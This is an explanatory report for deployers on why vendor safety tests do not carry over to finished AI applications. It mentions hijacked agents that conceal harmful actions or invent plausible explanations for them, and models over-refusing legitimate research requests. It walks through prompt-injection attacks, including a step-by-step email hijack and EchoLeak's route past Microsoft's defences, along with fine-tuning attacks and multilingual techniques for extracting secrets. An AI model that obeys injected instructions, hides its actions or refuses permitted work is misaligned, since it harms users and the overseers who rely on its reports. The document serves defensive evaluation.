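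Retrieval also changes which attacks work. An and colleagues used two automated methods to find text that, when added to a harmful question, would jailbreak Llama-3-8B. Most of the jailbreaks found without retrieval failed once the model was given retrieved documents. When they optimised the attacks against a fixed set of documents, the attacks worked well on that set but less well in a live system, because the added text altered the search query, which brought up different documents. A deployer that replays a vendor's known jailbreaks against its own assistant may therefore see nearly all of them fail, even though the assistant has become more likely to answer a harmful question that has no jailbreak text added.

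### Fine-tuning

A fine-tuned model is no longer exactly the model that the vendor tested. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) gave the classic demonstration in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on ordinary instructions and answers, with no intention of making the models harmful. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave each model 330 instructions that OpenAI's or Meta's usage policies forbade. GPT-4 scored the answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate was the share that scored 5. They kept the system prompt the same, so it could not explain the difference in rates.

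After one pass of fine-tuning on the Alpaca dataset, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate rose from 5.5 to 31.8 percent and Llama's from 0.3 to 16.1 percent. A second dataset, Dolly, had a slightly smaller effect. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may forget part of its safety training, or that training it to be useful may conflict with training it to be harmless. Adding 500 examples of safe behaviour to the Alpaca data reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate to 19.7 percent, still more than three times the original.

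Fine-tuning on deliberately harmful examples had a much larger effect. Ten examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate to 88.8 percent. Few deployers would do this on purpose, but because so little data can undo safety training, a deployer should know what is in its old service transcripts before training on them.

These models are long out of date. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) repeats the Dolly experiment on Llama-3.1-8B and two sizes of Qwen2.5. Harmfulness again rose substantially, to between 0.20 and 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. These scores can't be compared with the older percentages because the scoring method and training settings were different. Qi and colleagues had already found that higher learning rates (larger adjustments at each training step) did more damage. *DataRx* (2026) suggests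 that some earlier studies may have underestimated the danger because they used low learning rates and models that were unusually safe to begin with.

Fine-tuning a model for a real purpose, such as medicine, can make it less safe. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), which tests medical safety in Japanese over several turns of conversation, compares two Qwen3 models with medical versions fine-tuned from them. The safety score of the 8-billion-parameter model fell from 5.60 to 4.50, and that of the 32-billion-parameter model from 6.40 to 4.85. The larger model lost more, and its fine-tuned version scored below the original 8-billion-parameter model.

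*Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) reports a similar comparison for Qwen3-8B. When researchers changed only a patient's demographic details, the original model gave biased judgments in 6 of 40 pairs of cases and the medical version in 13 of 40. The difference is in the same direction as the other results, but the sample is small and the difference could be due to chance (Fisher's exact test on these counts gives *p* ≈ 0.11).

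Fine-tuning can make a model safer or less safe. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) examines methods that train only a small part of a model or a few added weights, and finds that they could preserve, degrade or improve safety. Only Gemma became significantly less safe on average. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) finds that the UltraMedical family of medical models was consistently safer than the models it was fine-tuned from, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe. In *Code Red!*, Al-Kaswan, Deatc and colleagues (2025) gave 70 models 509 harmful programming requests, such as requests for malware, and found that some fine-tuned models did significantly worse than their base models.

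Part of this disagreement may come from the measurements. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, found that fine-tuned models can respond to safety tests with incoherent text, which automated judges do not label reliably. Whether fine-tuning appeared to have harmed a model could depend on the benchmark or the judge. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a project for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, recommends repeating both the fine-tuning and the evaluation several times under varied settings. A single before-and-after comparison can therefore make fine-tuning look more or less harmful than it is. A deployer that fine-tunes its model every month has a new model to check each month.

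### Do better models stay safe?

One could object that these experiments mostly found failures in weak models. The latest models are much better than those in the older studies, and a vendor that trains its model well enough should get one that stays safe whatever a deployer adds.

Several results support this. In the retrieval experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave unsafe answers to only 0.7 percent of questions when the documents were safe. An and colleagues found that the order of models from safest to least safe stayed mostly the same with retrieval, and Phi-4 was the safest in the newer benchmark both with and without documents. Gupta and Tanwisuth found that the ability to separate safe from unsafe requests depended mainly on the model and hardly at all on the prompt. In *JMedEthicBench*, many commercial models kept high safety scores throughout a conversation. Pruning a model may also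 protect it against later fine-tuning. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, models pruned before the Dolly training were less harmful afterwards than unpruned ones, by 88 percent for the 8-billion-parameter model but only 32 percent for the largest.

So a model's safety in the vendor's tests is a useful guide to its safety in an application, at least for harms that the vendor trained it to avoid. But the guide is sometimes wrong, and deployers could not have known in advance when it would be. Qwen-2.5-7B fell from third place to last with retrieval, and the larger Qwen3 model lost its advantage after medical training. Even Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered unsafely 6.8 percent of the time when the retrieved documents were unsafe, more than 20 times its rate without documents.

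The evidence is also thinnest for the newest models. Indira Saravanan and Fraser did not test commercial models because their questions would have broken the providers' terms of service, and the fine-tuning comparisons from 2025 and 2026 used open-weight models well behind the frontier. Gupta and Tanwisuth tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, but on only 28 to 30 requests each because of the cost. Of the requests given to all 13 models, eight were unsafe. A model that refused all eight could still fail on up to about 31 percent of similar requests, at 95 percent confidence. These results show neither that the latest models are fragile nor that they stay safe in every configuration.

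OpenAI's tests of Astra in its standard and Daybreak Blue forms show that configuration still makes a large difference in frontier models. OpenAI intended this difference, but a deployer can cause one by accident.

Better training also cannot target failures that only the deployer can define, such as breaking the retailer's 30-day limit on refunds. If the system prompt states the rule, a more capable model will probably follow it more often, but how often depends on the deployer's prompt, files and customers.

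A vendor's test results should still affect a deployer's estimate of how likely a failure is. Suppose a deployer thinks there is a 30 percent chance that its assistant has a particular fault, such as giving dangerous medical advice, and that the vendor's model would test clean 90 percent of the time if the finished assistant is sound and 45 percent of the time if it is faulty. A clean result then lowers the estimate to about 18 percent. If the deployer then finds nothing with its own test, which would catch the fault 80 percent of the time and never raises a false alarm, the estimate drops to about 4 percent.

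The figures are invented, but the vendor's result is informative because of the gap between 45 and 90 percent. There would be no such gap for the 30-day rule, because the vendor's tests would come out the same whether or not the assistant followed it. The retailer's estimate would then stay at 30 percent until someone tried to return a sofa after the 30 days had passed.

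## How tools and permissions create failures outside the model

System prompts, retrieved documents and fine-tuning change a model's output, while tools turn that output into actions, such as sending an email or issuing a refund. The application performs these actions with permissions the deployer gave it, so the damage from a model's mistake depends partly on decisions the model vendor had no part in.

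### From a stranger's email to an action

Suppose the furniture retailer gives its staff an assistant that can search, summarise and send mail. An indirect prompt injection could then work as follows:

1. A stranger emails the retailer. Most of the message looks like an ordinary enquiry, but part of it is an instruction meant for the assistant. The stranger needs no password, only the retailer's address.
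2. An employee asks the assistant to summarise the morning's mail. The application fetches the new messages and adds their text to the model's input, along with the system prompt and the employee's request.
3. The model should treat the stranger's message as data to summarise. Instead, it treats part of the message as an instruction.
4. The model requests a tool call, for example to find supplier invoices and forward them to an outside address. The application runs the call under the employee's account. The mail server accepts it because the employee is allowed to forward mail.
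5. The employee sees a normal summary, which may not mention the stranger's message at all.

The third step can happen because nothing firmly separates instructions from data. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* explains that current agents generally combine the developer's trusted instructions and the task's data in a single input. (CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was called the US AI Safety Institute when it released this work in January 2025.) Databases have a similar weakness, but programmers can check database inputs against a fixed format. Natural language has no such format, as Reddy and Gujral point out in *EchoLeak* (2025).

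The model makes its mistake in step 3, and the application acts on it in step 4. The table shows what the same mistake could cause in four versions of the assistant.

| What the assistant can do | Possible result of the mistake |
|---|---|
| Summarise text that the employee pastes in | The employee reads a misleading summary |
| Search the mailbox and display links | A link carries private mail to an outsider |
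| Send mail | The employee's account forwards invoices or sends phishing messages to colleagues |
| Run programs | The stranger's software runs on the retailer's computer |

With the first version, the mistake is nearly harmless. The summary might contain a phishing link, but the employee would have to click it. With the last version, the stranger may gain a way into the retailer's network. A test that only counts how often the model follows planted instructions would give all four versions the same score.

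### Tests of hijacked agents

CAISI's evaluation used AgentDojo, a test framework from researchers at ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, Slack and a bank. In each test, the agent encounters data containing an attack while working on a legitimate task. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the attacker's task. CAISI's agents ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models that had best resisted AgentDojo's attacks.

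The strongest existing attack succeeded 11 percent of the time. Red teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on some workspace tasks and tested them on others, where the strongest one succeeded 81 percent of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings. A company that only replayed known attacks would have greatly underestimated the risk.

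CAISI also looked separately at five attacker goals, from sending an innocuous email to stealing files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The attacks succeeded 57 percent of the time on average, but both the success rate and the potential harm varied widely between goals. Getting the agent to run a malicious program was both easy and dangerous. Stealing files in bulk was harder, but would do so much damage that even a low success rate is worrying.

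*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports a much larger test. Gray Swan, an AI security firm, ran a public competition in March and April 2025, sponsored by the UK institute and several vendors. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents to break their own deployment policies. The agents ran on 22 models, and the 44 scenarios gave them simulated tools in areas such as finance, healthcare and customer support. Participants did not know which model they were attacking. An automated judge assessed each submission, and human experts reviewed appeals.

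More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and no model withstood the attacks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) gives success rates of 5.7 percent for direct attacks, where the participant spoke to the agent, and 27.1 percent for indirect ones. For prohibited actions, the rates were 4.2 and 36.8 percent. (These rates are per user session, which would explain why they exceed the share of all attempts that succeeded.) Participants chose their own methods, and the scenarios may not have been equally hard, so the attack route may not explain the whole gap. Still, a jailbreak test in which the user types every attack would have missed the indirect attacks, which succeeded more often. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes a similar difference in OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6, with low failure rates for direct attacks and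 higher ones for attacks that arrive through tools and outside content.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses about 272,000 attempts by 464 participants against 13 models in a follow-up competition. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent performed the harmful action and, unlike in the earlier competition, gave no sign of it in its final reply. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A fake marketing message gets the assistant to mark an email about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The attack needs no dangerous tool because the assistant has permission to mark mail as read.

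The attacks' success rate ranged from 0.5 percent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model's score on a test of scientific knowledge poorly predicted its resistance, so a deployer cannot assume that a more capable model is harder to hijack. Agents that used tools through text were generally the most vulnerable, but Opus 4.5 was most vulnerable when it operated a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard.

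Attackers could also reuse successful attacks. One template, with small changes, worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models. Attacks that worked against Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models between 44 and 81 percent of the time.

Unlike most real attackers, these competitors could see the conversation before the attack and knew exactly which tool call they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks, not as a forecast of how often real attacks succeed. But competitors could plant text in only one place and could not adapt to the agent's response within a conversation. And since CAISI's attacks carried over to settings they were not written for, some real attackers may not need detailed knowledge of their target.

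### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can usually send another email. The arithmetic is the same as for a tester looking for a rare fault: in *k* independent attempts that each succeed with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If each attack attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. A success rate that looks low in a vendor's test can therefore mean a high risk for anyone who faces a persistent attacker.

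The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that the result of one attempt does not affect the next. The table checks these assumptions by comparing the formula's predictions with published results from CAISI and two sets of published results from Gray Swan's benchmarks. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for Opus 5 from Anthropic's system card, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

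| Model | Success with one attempt | Number of attempts | Formula's prediction | Observed success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 25 | almost 100% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

The formula overestimates the attacker's success in every row, probably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. In an extreme case, an attack might always work in one scenario out of 100 and never in the other 99. Its average success rate would be 1 percent, but 100 attempts in a randomly chosen scenario would still have only a 1 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Real tests fall between this case and full independence between attempts.

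The formula's estimate can also be too low, because attackers learn from failure. The jump from 11 to 81 percent in CAISI's evaluation came from writing better attacks, not from repeating the old ones. A deployer can lower the risk by blocking a sender after a few suspicious messages. The formula shows why a single-attempt rate is not enough, but a deployer that wants to know its risk after 100 attempts has to test 100 attempts, preferably with testers who change their approach as they go.

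An attacker can also send one message to many people. If an injection works in an average of 1 percent of inboxes and reaches 10,000 of them, the expected number of hijacked assistants is 100. This is true even if the results are not independent, but dependence makes the actual number less predictable, since the same wording might work in many inboxes or in none.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found a fault of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot and called it EchoLeak. Copilot works inside programs such as Outlook and Teams and can read the mail and files its user can read.

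Reddy and Gujral describe an attacker who has no account at the target organisation and no access to Copilot, and can only email an employee. The email contains instructions disguised as normal business text. When the employee later asks Copilot a question about work, Copilot retrieves the email along with internal material, follows the instructions, and places sensitive details in a reference to an outside address. The employee's software automatically contacts that address to display the answer, which sends the details to the attacker. The employee does not have to open the email or click on anything.

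Microsoft used a classifier to look for injected instructions, a filter to remove outside links from answers, and an interface that could load content only from approved sites. The researchers found a way past each of these defences. Microsoft fixed the fault on its own servers in May 2025, before the public disclosure in June, and reported no evidence that anyone had exploited it. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated the fault's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

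A model-level test could have shown that the model sometimes obeys instructions in an email. But the leak also required an application that put a stranger's email and confidential files into the same input, and an interface that automatically contacted outside addresses. If either had been missing, the same mistake by the model would not have caused a leak.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case in which a prompt injection caused concrete data theft in a production system, although the theft took place only in the researchers' demonstration. The claim to be first also needs some qualification, because *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier fault in the same product, found in February 2024 and fixed that July. In that case, an injected email made Copilot collect private mail and hide it in a link. Unlike EchoLeak, the earlier attack worked only if the user clicked the link.

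Other products have had similar faults, including ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user connected it to Gmail. The stolen data left from OpenAI's servers, so a company that monitored only its own network and computers might have seen nothing unusual. OpenAI fixed the fault in August 2025. The evidence again comes from researchers, not known victims.

Preventing such leaks can make an assistant less useful. Reddy and Gujral recommend keeping outside emails strictly apart from internal documents, and report that Microsoft introduced options to stop Copilot from using outside communications in some contexts. Using these options better protects an organisation, but Copilot may then leave out a customer's email when an employee asks about that customer's order.

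### An outdated video component

Some application faults do not involve the model. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* draws on more than 80 exercises that Microsoft's red team had carried out by October 2024. One of the products processed video with an outdated version of FFmpeg, a widely used video and audio program. That version had a server-side request forgery flaw, which lets an outsider trick a server into making requests on the outsider's behalf. An attacker could upload a specially made video file to reach the company's internal resources and gain privileges that an ordinary user should not have.

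This attack needs no jailbreak or prompt injection. A model that refused every harmful request would not have prevented it, and no test of the model through its API would have found it. The developers updated FFmpeg and moved it to an isolated environment without network access. The isolation also limits the damage if someone finds another flaw in FFmpeg later.

The review also mentions that outside researchers showed an eavesdropper could reconstruct encrypted answers from GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot by studying the lengths of the pieces in which they arrived. The fix was to change how the services transmitted data.

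In another exercise, the red team combined both kinds of weakness. It used prompts in a less common language to discover the names of the application's internal functions. It then planted text that got the application to write a script calling those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data. A tester who looked only at the model might have dismissed the first step as a minor disclosure, while a conventional software tester might never have tried it. Microsoft does not say how often its team found such combinations, so the example does not show how common they are.

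### What vendors' training against injection covers

Vendors now train and test their models against prompt injection, and one could argue that deployers will soon be able to leave the problem to them. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra against its automated attacker, GPT-Red. It reports that in its internal tests of indirect injection, the share of attacks the model resisted rose from 96.23 to 99.79 percent, so failures became about 18 times rarer. Anthropic reports that Opus 5's largest improvements in agentic safety were in resisting injection across coding, computer use and browser use.

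The table gives vendors' figures for different product surfaces, the ways a model reaches outside content and acts on it. Anthropic published the Opus 4.5 figures itself. VentureBeat took the Opus 4.6 figures from that model's system card, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports the browser result for Opus 5.

| Model | Surface | Without added safeguards | With safeguards |
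|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Browser | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 0% in 200 attempts | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, one attempt | 17.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, 200 attempts | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Coding, tools and computer use, 15 attempts | – | 8.5% |

For Opus 5, the browser tests recorded no successful attacks in 129 scenarios.

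The improvement is real, and it gives deployers a good reason to compare models before choosing one. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also recommends this, since models differ so much. But figures from different developers can be hard to compare. On Gray Swan's benchmark with 15 attempts, Anthropic's card reports attack success rates of 2.0 percent for Opus 5 and 20.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's card reports 27.0 percent for Sol on what it describes as a set of 1,810 attacks from the same competition series. The set of attacks or the configuration probably differed, so a buyer cannot directly compare Opus 5's 2.0 percent with Astra's 8.5 percent.

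Some vendors also publish less than others. In a comparison from spring 2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic had published results for four surfaces, OpenAI a single score for one surface, and Google none for its Gemini 3 models. OpenAI has published more since then.

Even the best results depend on how the model is deployed. Opus 4.6 withstood every attack in the coding test, but more than a sixth of first attack attempts succeeded when it worked through a graphical interface. Neither result may carry over to a deployer's own application. Much of the protection for Opus 4.5 came from safeguards that Anthropic had added around its browser extension, which another company's browser agent may lack. The 129 scenarios without a successful attack are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 2.3 percent in similar scenarios. OpenAI has also said that prompt injection may never be fully solved,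 according to The Decoder.

Testing is moving closer to real products. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a public bug bounty, co-sponsored by several vendors, for injections against production agent harnesses, the software that runs a model and connects it to its tools. Bounty hunters can learn how a harness behaves with its own tools and settings, but not what the retailer's assistant can do with access to the retailer's order system.

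Vendor training reduces how often attacks succeed, while the permissions a deployer grants determine what a successful attack can do. Suppose the retailer's customer assistant receives 10,000 malicious messages a year and 0.2 percent of them succeed. If each of the 20 successes leads to an improper refund of $2,000, the retailer loses $40,000. If a better model cut the successes to two, the loss would fall to $4,000. If the retailer instead kept the old model and limited the assistant to refunds of $50 without staff approval, the loss would fall to $1,000. With both measures, it would be $100. These numbers are invented, and a refund limit doesn't prevent data theft, but changing permissions can reduce losses more than improving the model.

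Security engineers call this approach least privilege, meaning that each part of a system gets only the access it needs. A notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in the Federal Register (2026) lists it among the measures organisations have begun to apply to agents. Microsoft's red team justifies it by arguing that anyone who feeds a model untrusted input must assume that the model could produce any output and reveal any private information in its input.

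A deployer can test its application under this assumption without finding an injection that works. Testers can replace the model with a simple program that sends harmful tool calls, in a copy of the system that cannot affect real customers, and see which calls the application carries out. If the retailer's software refunds an order that belongs to someone else, or lets the assistant email the whole customer list to an outside address, it has a fault whatever the vendor's success rates are. This method also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. It does not measure how likely such a call is, so the retailer still needs to test with the real model.

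Connectors, which link an assistant to services such as a mailbox or a file store, need the same scrutiny in combination. It may be acceptable for an assistant to read either outside mail or confidential files, but one that reads both and can also send data out has all the capabilities that the EchoLeak attack required. The retailer may create this combination by switching on one more connector months after its tests.

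Confirmation steps can stop an action after the model has already made its mistake. OpenAI measured the effect of telling its agents when they had to ask for approval. It tested them in realistic workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, not injections. This confirmation policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0 to 7.4 percent, and Astra's from 6.8 to 4.3 percent. Astra depended much less on the policy, which supports the case for better models. But its rate of data exfiltration was 4.5 percent with the policy and 4.3 percent without it.

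OpenAI gave the agents this policy as written instructions, which a model can fail to follow. The retailer's software can instead hold every large refund until an employee approves it, so that no email can make the model skip this step. Dziemian and colleagues warn that a hijacked agent may invent a plausible explanation for its actions, so the approval screen should show the employee the amount and recipient directly from the tool call, not from the assistant's description. Testers should watch real employees use the screen, because someone who has approved dozens of correct refunds in a morning may not read the next one.

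## How users, languages and fields of use define harm

Whether an answer is a mistake often depends on who asked for it and what the application is for. If someone asks what to do with their savings, an application might reply, "I recommend starting with a diversified portfolio of low-cost index funds." *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues, 2025) includes this sentence among its examples of risky output.

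Few people would object to the reply if it came from a general chatbot. MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI safety benchmarks, accepts specialised advice if the model adds a disclaimer.

In a bank's adviser tool, the reply has to suit each client. Someone who owes money on three credit cards should probably pay those off first. A disclaimer may not satisfy the rules that apply to the bank.

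In a health service, the reply might go to a patient worried about paying for an operation. The service has no reason to recommend investments, and a patient who followed the advice could be unable to withdraw the money in time to pay the bill.

The reply would probably be acceptable under a vendor's general list of harms in all three settings. Such a list can also be too strict. A health service has to discuss overdoses with worried parents, but a filter written for the general public might classify the conversation as self-harm and block it. Microsoft also notes that a model's fabrications matter far more when it summarises patient records than when it helps with creative writing.

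### A list of risks for finance

Gehrmann and colleagues at the financial data company Bloomberg drew up 14 categories of risk for investment firms, brokers and their technology suppliers. Some, such as offensive language and discrimination, appear on most general lists. Others are specific to finance: "financial services impartiality" covers recommending a security or a broker, and "financial services misconduct" covers insider information, market manipulation and bribery. Another category covers subjects outside the application's business, and two more allow for local law and the features of a particular product.

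Firms still have to interpret the list for themselves. An assistant that recommends funds poses less risk at an investment manager, whose business is giving advice, than at a software company, which could become a financial adviser by accident. Whether a statement is a problem can also depend on its source. A statement that a company has two offshore banking units is acceptable if it comes from the annual report, but a leak if it comes from a confidential deal file.

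The Bloomberg team tested whether general-purpose filters could catch these risks, using data from four red-team exercises on financial question-answering systems. Annotators had labelled 5,898 of the 10,400 inputs unsafe. Specialists also wrote 649 ordinary business questions that no filter should flag. The team ran each of four open-weight filters twice, first with its standard instructions and then with instructions expanded to describe the financial risks.

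| Filter | Unsafe inputs caught: standard | Unsafe inputs caught: expanded | Ordinary questions flagged: standard | Ordinary questions flagged: expanded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 7% | 2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 22% | 23% | 0.2% | 5.2% |
| AEGIS | 17% | 22% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| ShieldGemma | 10% | 35% | 0.0% | 32.8% |

With standard instructions, the best filter missed more than three quarters of the unsafe inputs. Expanding the instructions helped ShieldGemma most, but it then flagged almost a third of the ordinary questions. On the red-team data, 79 percent of its flags were correct, because more than half of the inputs were unsafe. In a product where 1 percent of inputs are unsafe, every 10,000 inputs would include 100 unsafe ones. The same filter would catch 35 of them and also flag about 3,250 of the 9,900 ordinary inputs, so only about 1 percent of its flags would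 be correct.

The low catch rates partly reflect a difference in definitions. "Should I quit my job?" counts as a violation in a financial application because it is off topic, but general filters are not meant to block it. The filters also did badly on dangers they were built to detect, such as violence and self-harm. On a scale from 0 to 1 that combines missed violations and false alarms, Llama Guard 3 scored 0.94 on its developers' own test but only 0.34 on this group of risks in the financial data. These are older filters, and Gehrmann and colleagues did not test one trained on their own list. Their results show that general filters can miss a sector's risks, but not how well a specialised filter would do.

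### The Singapore challenge

An application can also give answers in a regulated field unrelated to its purpose. GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* (2026) describes a chatbot that the technology arm of Kasikornbank, a Thai bank, built to explain staff benefits. Testers tried it in Thai, Thai written in Roman letters, English, and a mixture of Thai and English. When they asked in Thai about shares on the Thai stock exchange, the chatbot named specific securities in a way that could be taken as investment guidance. The article does not compare this answer with the chatbot's answer to the same question in English, so language may not have been the cause.

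Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) studied the effect of language more directly in January 2026. Over 80 participants from 14 Asian countries attacked seven simulated applications, including a vending machine assistant and an invoice processor. They tested for data leakage by trying to obtain a secret text, or "flag", hidden in each application. They had three hours, half for attacking the applications in English and half for attacking versions in a language of their own country.

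In its initial observations, IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) compares one participant's attacks on the same application in two languages. The participant needed 1.09 hours and 58 techniques to succeed in English, but in Khmer a single simple question about whether the application knew any special words worked instantly.

This is one illustrative case, and the full report makes it harder to interpret. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026), published in June, mentions 58 attempts, not 58 techniques. It also says the participant used the same generic prompt in both languages, whereas the earlier document quoted a much more elaborate argument for the English attack. In another example in the report, a simple Khmer question failed to extract a secret, then succeeded when only the secret had changed, so the instant success may have been partly luck.

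The overall success rates are better evidence. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, with the regional figures averaged over all countries.

| Method of attack | English | Regional languages |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding the intent in indirect wording or dialect | 48.2% | 58.9% |
| Altering characters or asking for encoded text | 21.6% | 52.5% |
| Using politeness, role play or signs of authority | 37.6% | 26.3% |
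| Disguising the request as a legitimate task | 46.3% | 47.3% |

Altered characters and encoding worked more than twice as often in the regional languages as in English. Disguised tasks succeeded at almost the same rate in both, but appeals to politeness or authority worked better in English. Participants attacked the same seven applications in both halves, so practice may have raised the rates in whichever half came second. The applications ran on two fairly small models, with 27 billion parameters each, and a larger model might do better.

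IMDA assigned the models to countries based on the languages each model officially supported. A vendor's official support for a language is therefore weak evidence that an application will protect confidential information in that language.

A deployer needs test prompts in the language its own users write, including slang and mixtures of languages, and translating an English test would not be enough. Vietnamese participants solved their easy challenges within 30 minutes, but their Vietnamese prompts did not work as well on applications in other languages, such as Malay. Singaporean participants found that colloquial Malay extracted secrets more easily than formal Malay translated from English, but in Japanese, a formal request for the system prompt, worded like an official instruction, succeeded.

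### Users who mean no harm

Many people who get a harmful answer were not trying to provoke one. In the Bloomberg study, almost all filter configurations let through the question "Should I buy SPY today?", which refers to a fund that tracks large US companies. An investor could ask this in good faith, and the risk lies in the application's reply.

The same reply can be safe for one user and dangerous for another. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran et al., 2025) put everyday questions about health and money to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice wrote profiles of hypothetical users with low, medium and high vulnerability, based on factors such as debt, isolation and chronic illness. An AI judge then scored each answer for safety from 1 to 7, once without a profile and once with one.

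When the judge had no user profile, the answers scored about 5, or "safe". When it had the profile of a highly vulnerable user, the same answers scored about 3, or "somewhat unsafe". For users with low vulnerability, the scores stayed the same or rose.

Users may mention their circumstances, which gives the model a chance to adapt. The researchers therefore added one, three or five facts from the profiles to the questions. Scores for highly vulnerable users rose to almost 4, but remained about a point below the scores from a judge without the profile. The facts that professionals considered most relevant worked no better than those that users said they would probably disclose, and the two groups had mostly picked the same ones.

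The size of the drop in scores is uncertain because Kempermann and colleagues did not check the AI judge against human experts, and a judge that reads about someone's illness and debts may mark down almost any answer. But the drop appeared for all three models and in both fields, and it has a plausible explanation, since advice to cut spending on food carries different risks for a person with diabetes. A vendor testing a general model has to guess who will use it, whereas a debt charity can write test profiles from its own cases and have its advisers judge the answers.

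### When refusing is the failure

An application that gives investors a first overview of a company may have to answer questions about lawsuits or child labour, which a general filter could flag as sensitive. Gehrmann and colleagues suggest that experts in the field might judge these questions appropriate and add a disclaimer to the answers instead of blocking them. If a red team counted only harmful answers, a filter that blocked too many questions would score well even if it made the product useless.

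How much over-refusal to tolerate depends on what each kind of error costs. Let *u* be the share of requests that are unsafe, *M* the cost of answering an unsafe request, and *R* the cost of refusing a safe one. As before, *H* and *FA* are the shares of unsafe and safe requests that the application refuses. Then

expected cost per request = *u*(1 − *H*)*M* + (1 − *u*)*FA* × *R*

In the earlier example based on Gupta and Tanwisuth's averages, a stricter system prompt raised *H* from 74 to 82 percent and *FA* from 4 to 7 percent. The stricter prompt lowers expected harm only if 0.08*uM* is greater than 0.03(1 − *u*)*R*. If one request in 1,000 is unsafe, answering an unsafe request must do about 375 times as much harm as refusing a safe one. If one in ten is unsafe, the ratio falls to about 3.4. The vendor does not know *u*, *M* or *R* for someone else's product.

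Models differ widely in how often they refuse requests. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models 141 requests for help with protein design. The requests came in sets of three that posed the same task for a human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and one from a toxin or an even more tightly controlled organism. The system prompt described every model as a helpful computational biology research assistant. Refusal rates ranged from under 1 percent to about 95 percent across models.

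A low refusal rate isn't enough to recommend a model for this work. Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 requests with an explicitly harmful aim, which every model should refuse, and tried each one five times. Three models each refused only once in 75 trials. The researchers measured how well each model tells requests apart by subtracting its refusal rate for the human proteins from its rate for the most dangerous group. Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, although it ranked seventh by overall refusal rate.

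But this score counts every refusal in the most dangerous group as correct, even though the requests in the main test had a legitimate research purpose. A vaccine developer might need answers to them, while a school would probably want its application to refuse them all. The researchers, who work for a private company, had seen routine tasks refused in their own work, so they have a reason to care about over-refusal. They do not settle which refusals are right for another organisation.

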